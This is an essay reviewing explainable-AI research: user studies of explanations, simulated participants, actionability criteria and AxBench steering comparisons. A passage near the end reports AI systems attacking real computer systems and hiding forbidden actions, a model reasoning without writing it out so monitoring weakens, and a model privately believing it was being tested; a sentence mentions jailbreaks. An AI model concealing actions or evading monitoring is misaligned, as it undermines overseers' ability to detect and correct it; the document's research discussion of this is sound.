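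Sources gave the best average, although participants clicked on them in fewer than 30% of the cases where they were available. Explanations also misled participants less when they contained a visible contradiction. In one explanation, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers with such explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation.

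*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who had little chance of checking the answers themselves. The participants were high school graduates, who were given difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned money for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. The third column below is calculated from the published accuracy and the share of right answers that participants accepted.

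| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was correct | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures contradict this, because false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, but most of the increase was in correct ones.

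The most promising result is that people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they were given arguments on both sides. This needs a larger test because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

People can be persuaded even on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for 200 answers to common-sense questions. Arguments written by language models shifted the ratings and could move people towards implausible answers.

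### Preferring the system that helps less

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that researchers can't just ask people which explanations helped them, because people can't tell. The study gave participants 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI system, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer.

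The system gave two kinds of explanation. Deductive explanations, as Buçinca and colleagues call them, listed the main ingredients the system had recognised. Inductive explanations showed four photographs of meals that the system had classed as similar. Of the 102 participants in the final analysis, 65 saw both kinds, each for half of the meals. The others received either recommendations without explanations or no help.

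Most participants (63%) preferred the ingredient lists, and they also trusted them more. But when the system was wrong, participants gave the correct answer 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs. In one case, the system mistook a photograph of churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Seeing pictures of fries beside it made the mistake easy to spot.

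The lists, the preferred explanation, were worse only when the system made a mistake. When the system was right, participants scored 81% with the lists and 78% with the photographs, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy was also about the same with both. If these figures held elsewhere, photographs would be better for a system that was wrong more than about one time in six.

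Explanations of either kind raised participants' accuracy from 68% to 74%, a better result than Bansal and colleagues found. However, participants working with the system still did no better than the system alone, which was right 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues also ran a prediction test, in which 183 other people saw the same kinds of explanation and guessed what the system would decide. Most preferred the photographs, and participants were 64% accurate with either kind of explanation. A team that relied on this test would not have known that the lists hid the system's errors. The researchers think the results differ because a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it. Asking people to think aloud while deciding also seemed to change their behaviour, since 8 of the 11 further participants who did so preferred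 the photographs.

That is a reason not to use prediction tests as evidence of better decisions, but they still measure something useful, because an auditor who wants to know how a system will treat certain applicants has to predict its outputs.

Other studies have also found a gap between opinion and performance. *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that a rise in an explanation's rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in accuracy on film reviews. Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw explanations chosen by a researcher considered the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but there was no significant gain in accuracy.

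### How many papers include a study with people

Experiments like these are uncommon, but estimates of how uncommon vary widely. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained certain phrases about testing with people. The researchers read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a study with people in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

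The second search is too narrow to support that percentage. It looked for words such as "human" or "user" shortly before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview", but didn't include "study". It would have missed Bansal and colleagues' experiment with 1,626 people, because the abstract mentions "user studies" and none of the required phrases. It would also have missed the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, whose abstract refers to "online experiments". The search terms for *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) included both "user" and "user study".

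Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, so they can't know how many contained a study with people. The 0.7% covers only papers that advertised such a study in particular words and turned out to have one. They acknowledge that their search may be imprecise, and point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%.

In another audit, *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that all included user studies, far more than 128. If all of them were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. The two collections don't match exactly, so this isn't a proper estimate, but it suggests that the headline figure is several times too low.

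An older survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found a much higher rate of user testing. Of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five tested explanations with users, and one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence. The survey also counted a different kind of paper. A broad search of titles and abstracts includes papers that only apply an existing explanation method to new data, and their authors have less reason to test the method on people.

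The true share of papers with a user study across the whole field is therefore uncertain, but it is probably between 1% and 20%, depending on which papers count. The more reliable finding from Suh and colleagues is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers they read (46%) used the language of human testing but included no such test. Some had only compared their results with human labels. Others called their method explainable by design and saw no need to test it.

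Many existing studies have serious faults. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers lacked a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, could not be reproduced, or did not discuss their limitations. The participants and settings were also very different from those in real use. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report the number of participants, and several used only two or three experts. Some simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

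These faults matter more than the exact percentage. Without a baseline, a user study can't separate the effect of an explanation from everything else in the experiment, so even hundreds of such studies are not a substantial body of evidence.

### What a sound study needs

Participants should be the people who will use the explanations, or resemble them in relevant ways. Online workers are suitable for testing a chatbot that answers general questions, but they can't stand in for doctors. Palod and colleagues, for example, chose their substitutes deliberately. They wanted people who could follow a scientific explanation but not solve the problem, so they recruited high school graduates and asked how familiar each problem was.

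The study also needs a group that gets the model's answer without an explanation. If the model normally displays a confidence score, this group should see it too. Otherwise, researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that comes from the answer or the score.

A third group should get a placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but contains no information about why the model gave its output. Suppose moderators judge 70% of posts correctly with the model's label alone, 75% when the software also highlights random words, and 76% with the real highlights. Five of the six percentage points gained would then come from having any highlights at all, perhaps because they make moderators read more carefully. Without the placebo group, researchers would attribute all six to the information in the explanation.

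None of the decision experiments described above included a placebo, so when explanations made people accept more answers, the researchers could not tell whether the content or the mere presence of an explanation had convinced them.

A placebo must also be believable. If random highlights fall on words such as "the" and "of", moderators may notice and stop trusting the model, which would make the real highlights look better than they are. A better placebo would be highlights from a different model that chose the same label. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* made this kind of comparison with written explanations, though its predictors were language models instead of people.

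Researchers should decide how many participants they need before they start. If they keep adding people until a difference appears significant, they will eventually find one by chance. A standard formula gives the approximate number of answers, *n*, needed in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

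Detecting a rise from 61% to 71% takes about 350 answers per group. Detecting a rise from 61% to 63%, close to what Hong and Roth observed, would take about 9,200. These figures hold only if every answer is independent, so researchers who collect many answers from each person need more answers in total.

Kim and colleagues followed this practice. They used a pilot study to calculate that they needed at least 300 people and published their plan before collecting the data. They then recruited 320 and excluded 12 using rules they had set in advance.

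Finally, the study should measure performance as well as opinion, and report performance separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. An overall average would have hidden the difference that Buçinca and colleagues found between ingredient lists and photographs. The intensive care experiment planned at Dagstuhl would also record nurses' choices before they see the advice. Opinions are still worth recording, because people may not use an explanation they dislike.

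### Language models in place of participants

A study that meets all these conditions is expensive, which makes it more appealing to use AI systems as virtual participants, as Longo and colleagues proposed in their manifesto.

*ConSim* (2025) used language models to predict a classifier's outputs from explanations, on a scale that would be impractical with people. The paper presents these simulated users as an approximation that can justify running a human study, not as a replacement for one. It cites a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues, in which conclusions from simulated users tended to agree with those from human studies.

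The lead researcher, Antonin Poché, later found serious problems with the approach. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the *ConSim* experiments with newer models and more kinds of explanation. A simulator typically received a description of the task, some examples with the classifier's outputs, and explanations, then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the new texts, as in Hase and Bansal's test.

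The explanations made little difference. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the label names, with no examples or explanations. Always giving the true label would score 50%, so the simulators must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without being told anything about the classifier, presumably because the same texts misled both.

The content of an explanation also made little difference. One task was to sort short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method linked the dentist label to words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Simulators scored 71.2% with both. Poché and colleagues think the simulators were mostly classifying the biographies themselves, though they accept that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused.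 Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing the label names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, so that simulators would need the explanations. But this let an explanation help just by revealing which class was which. Poché and colleagues made up an explanation that only named the predicted label, such as "surgeon". It beat every genuine method of the same type, even though it showed nothing about how the classifier worked.

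People can take the first shortcut too, which is why Hase and Bansal balanced their test inputs. But nobody knows whether a language model takes it as often as a particular group of people would. Poché and colleagues tested only fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and without written reasoning. The best current models might make better use of explanations, or they might be even more likely to solve the task themselves. Explanations helped most on tasks that were hard for the simulators, such as telling anger from annoyance, and fewer tasks would be hard for stronger models.

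Hong and Roth's experiment allows a more direct comparison, because language models took the same kind of test as the 28 volunteers. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 31 percentage points on average and of a stronger one by about 15, while people gained only 2. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the language models judged explanations from three models and the volunteers judged only those from GPT-4. Where both judged the same items, the language model's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, and chance would give about 50%. A team that used only simulated participants would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful.

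Research outside explainable AI also supports caution about using language models in place of people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) accepts that models often give the same answers as people, but argues that they can't simulate people in situations too far from their training data. A new kind of explanation may well be such a situation. The paper also found that different models gave substantially different responses. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), a study of home heating choices, cites earlier work that treats simulated answers as a useful addition to human ones but not a direct substitute.

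Simulated participants can still get the general direction of an effect right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, arguments for and against an answer shifted the plausibility ratings of both people and language models. Simulated participants are therefore more useful for planning a study than for measuring how much an explanation helps.

Virtual participants also don't solve the problem of sample size in the way Longo and colleagues hoped. Running one model 1,000 times under different names gives a precise estimate of how that model behaves. If the model differs from people by ten percentage points, an estimate from 10,000 runs will still be off by about ten points, but with a smaller margin of error.

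Simulated moderators could still save money in the early stages. A team with ten ways of displaying highlights might use them to find confusing instructions or software faults before hiring real moderators. The team should not use them to decide which displays to drop unless an earlier test has shown that simulated and real moderators rank displays in the same order.

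## Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Many papers propose explanation methods without naming a decision that an experiment with people could study. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has enough methods but lacks a criterion for success. They propose actionability as the criterion, defined as the extent to which an explanation leads people to a concrete decision or intervention they would not otherwise have made.

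### Concreteness and validation

Orgad and colleagues count only decisions that serve a purpose outside explanation research, such as making a model safer or overriding its advice. They rate research on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a vague remark that their findings could help with safety to full instructions. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action works.

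Their example of research low on both scales is a 2021 study by Geva and colleagues, which described certain layers of a language model as a memory but recommended no action. Some research on scientific models is high on concreteness but low on validation. It proposes ways to check such models so that scientists can trust their predictions, but nobody has shown that the checks do this. Methods for editing a model's stored facts are high on both scales. Their developers built on the memory idea, specified what to change inside the model, and demonstrated the results.

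Orgad and colleagues don't discuss the fourth combination, which hardly makes sense, because nobody can validate an action that nobody has specified.

As evidence that too little research is actionable, they report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret. The share could be higher elsewhere, since people who submit to such a workshop presumably think their work is actionable. But the figure includes papers that only one reviewer flagged, and there is no comparable figure for another workshop. They also cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that most citations of interpretability papers don't credit those papers with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model.

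### The checklist and the measures

Orgad and colleagues give researchers a six-point checklist. The examples here apply it to an imaginary team that explains a hate speech classifier.

1. Define a goal, such as removing fewer harmless posts.
2. Identify the audience, here the moderators.
3. Propose an action. Moderators might get a second opinion whenever the highlight contains only the name of a group.
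4. Carry out the action and measure its effects.
5. Test it in realistic conditions, with real posts and the model actually in use.
6. Judge success with measures of actionability.

The measures depend on the kind of decision.

| Decision | Measure | What researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a model | Comparative utility | Whether the method beats ordinary ones, such as better instructions or further training |
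| Changing a model | Mechanistic faithfulness | Whether altering the identified parts has the predicted effect |
| Changing a model | Generalisation | Whether the finding holds for other models, inputs and training runs |
| Changing a model | Specificity | Whether unrelated abilities stay the same |
| Using a model | Task enhancement | Whether people decide better or faster |
| Using a model | Understandability | Whether the intended readers can follow the explanation |
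| Using a model | Reliability | Whether similar cases get consistent explanations |
| Governing models | Feasible oversight | Whether audits and other controls become cheaper or more practical |

The tests in the software frameworks mostly compare explanation methods with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". The most demanding addition is comparative utility, which compares explanations with other ways of solving the same problem. If a developer can fix a fault by rewording the instructions, an explanation that leads to a slower and weaker fix has little practical value.

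One of their examples is a system that matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost by using uncertainty estimates to decide which model should answer. However, they concede in their appendix that the system used a separate scoring function and did not directly use interpretability techniques.

### Comparing methods that work inside the model

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had already compared such methods with ordinary ones in *AxBench*. They focused especially on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), extra networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model labels each pattern, for example as "Golden Gate Bridge". If the label is right, measuring the pattern should show whether a text is about the bridge, and strengthening it should make the model write about the bridge.

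Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For methods that need training, they supplied 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it. The simplest such method, difference in means, averages the internal activity *h* over each half and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The result, *w*, is a direction in the model's internal activity. To detect the concept, researchers measure how far the activity on a new text points in that direction. To steer the model, they replace *h* with *h* + α*w* as it generates text, where α sets the strength.

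In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any mark is zero, the score is zero, so an answer that talks about the bridge but ignores the question scores zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on the other five. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

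The table shows the published results averaged over each model's two layers. Detection is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so chance is 0.50. LoRA and LoReFT are kinds of fine-tuning (further training) that use little compute, and ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
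| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Prompting performed much better on the larger model, while the methods that work on internal activity did not improve. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect SAEs to catch up with prompting as models grow.

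Difference in means did as well as any method at detection but poorly at steering. But the detection test may have been easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.91.

Some of the SAEs' poor results came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the pattern that best separated the training examples, the detection score rose to 0.92. But the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so a pattern that reliably indicates a concept may still be a poor way to control it.

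Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut these findings. They report that SAEs nearly match LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the patterns. That is a large improvement, but LoRA performed far worse than prompting on the larger model.

The comparison also depends on which methods count as products of interpretability. Wu and colleagues treat LoReFT as an ordinary fine-tuning baseline, while Orgad and colleagues list the technique behind it, representation fine-tuning, among interpretability's successes. AxBench's steering score measures only how well a method adds a concept to an answer. Wu and colleagues note that users can get around prompting and fine-tuning with jailbreaks, inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A method that scored lower on AxBench might still be useful if it resisted jailbreaks better.

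MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in a network. According to Orgad and colleagues, it compares methods for finding the circuit that performs a task and methods for finding where the network represents a particular variable. In a network that adds numbers, the circuit would be the parts that do the addition, and a variable might be the digit to carry. Researchers previously had no common test for either kind of method. A good result on MIB shows that a method locates mechanisms well, but researchers still have to show that knowing their location improves a decision.

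### Foundations before more methods

In another 2026 position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues agree that new methods are not the main need. They say the field has invented methods too early, before settling what an explanation is, which properties it needs, how to evaluate it and how people will use it.

One study used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% gave a formal definition of their goal and 11% included a user study.

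The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. That agreement is high enough to support the finding that most papers propose methods, but the low figures are much less certain. If the model mislabelled 12% of the papers without a user study as having one, the estimate would be about 12% even if no paper had one.

The sample also doesn't quite match the argument. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize explanations of existing models, not models simple enough to understand directly. But half of the sampled papers claimed to mainly study models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter mainly studied explanations of existing models.

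They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. These responses were more positive than those in Dhaini and colleagues' interviews, although people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Without a measure of quality, neither group could easily tell whether explanations had really helped.

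Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness, names a real application, and evaluates the explanation with people in that setting. The last two questions overlap heavily with Orgad and colleagues' checklist. Neither group wants to stop work on new methods.

Orgad and colleagues consider a demonstrated improvement the main missing test. This improvement can come from changing a model without showing a user anything. Moshkovitz and colleagues focus instead on people, and treat action as one of four connected problems, alongside definitions, properties and evaluation.

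AxBench supports both positions. Wu and colleagues showed that prompting worked better than SAEs without having to agree on what a "concept" is. But when SAEs failed, it was hard to tell how much was due to the labels, the patterns or the steering method. Practical tests can catch such a failure early, and clearer definitions help researchers find its cause.

One objection is that methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning's progress was clear because its predictions kept getting more accurate. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image classification contest that became computer vision's measure of progress. That would be hard to reconcile with the paper itself, which rejects a single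 universal benchmark for evaluation with people.

### Research that pays off late

Two leading AI companies have moved towards practical goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific problems.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing models' cognition.

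One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that investigators need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions.

These decisions show what the companies need, but not that a short deadline produces better explanations. A university laboratory can wait for results in a way that a company with a misbehaving model can't. Orgad and colleagues themselves give an example of research that took years to prove useful. Papers from 2021 and 2022 described induction heads, parts of a network that help it learn from examples in its input. That work influenced the design of Mamba, a new kind of language model, which they date to 2024. Under an 18-month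 limit, the first of those papers would have counted as a failure.

David Bau defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody can yet know which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want to track actionability without requiring every project to show it immediately. That answers the objection only if reviewers apply the criterion with restraint. If reviewers expect an action from every paper, researchers can easily add a speculative one. It would be better to judge exploratory work by whether its findings are true, and to require evidence of usefulness from papers that claim to be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.

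### Useful actions from false explanations

A false explanation can lead to a good decision. Suppose an explanation wrongly blames a hate speech classifier's errors on usernames. The developers remove usernames from the training data and, while doing so, find and delete thousands of duplicate posts. The new classifier is measurably more accurate.

This weakens Orgad and colleagues' claim that successful applications are evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. Their measures of mechanistic faithfulness and specificity could reveal the error, but a team that measured only the improvement would miss it. Giving other developers a placebo explanation would help show whether the benefit came only from looking more closely at the data.

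An explanation can be a useful lead even when its faithfulness is uncertain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction rather than faithfulness itself, but the descriptions still helped auditors discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers supported such findings with independent methods, which is necessary when an explanation might be false.

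Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that because acting on an unfaithful explanation is dangerous, actionability is a necessary complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it". Faithfulness alone isn't enough either. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of an explanation that correctly tells people the model would have made a different decision about them if their age or race were different, neither of which they can change.

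Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest treating self-explanations as arguments to examine rather than as accounts of the model's reasoning. A model might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to a doctor. This seems to conflict with their insistence on faithfulness, unless the need for faithfulness depends on what the explanation is used for. The doctor can check an argument about a patient against the medical record, however the model produced it, but a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know what caused the error.

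### Usefulness for one task at a time

A method that improves one decision may not improve others, as the gap between detection and steering in AxBench shows. Orgad and colleagues' measure of generalisation covers changes of model and setting, but a method could do well on it and still be useful for only one purpose.

Like Schuff and colleagues, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to test automatic scores with people before relying on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose testing whether higher-scoring explanations help people do a particular task better, such as whether moderators make better decisions with highlights that score higher on comprehensiveness.

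Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes a way to check whether a task leaves room for explanations to help. Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. An explanation calculated from the input and the model's output gives this decision-maker no new information, so it can help real people only by making the existing information easier to use.

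Suppose 70% of reported posts are acceptable, so always keeping them would be right 70% of the time. An ideal decision-maker who could read the posts would be right 90% of the time, a gain of 20 percentage points. But if that decision-maker could reach 88% from the moderators' own judgements alone, reading the posts as well would add only 2 points. Hullman and colleagues would advise against testing explanations on this task. A trial that found no benefit would be weak evidence against the explanations, because they had so little to add.

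Measuring value across many possible outcomes would also fix a problem with Orgad and colleagues' definition. Suppose auditors use a faithful explanation to check a model, correctly find no fault, and let the release go ahead as planned. The explanation changed no decision, so by a strict reading it wasn't actionable. It was still valuable, because a different finding would have stopped the release.
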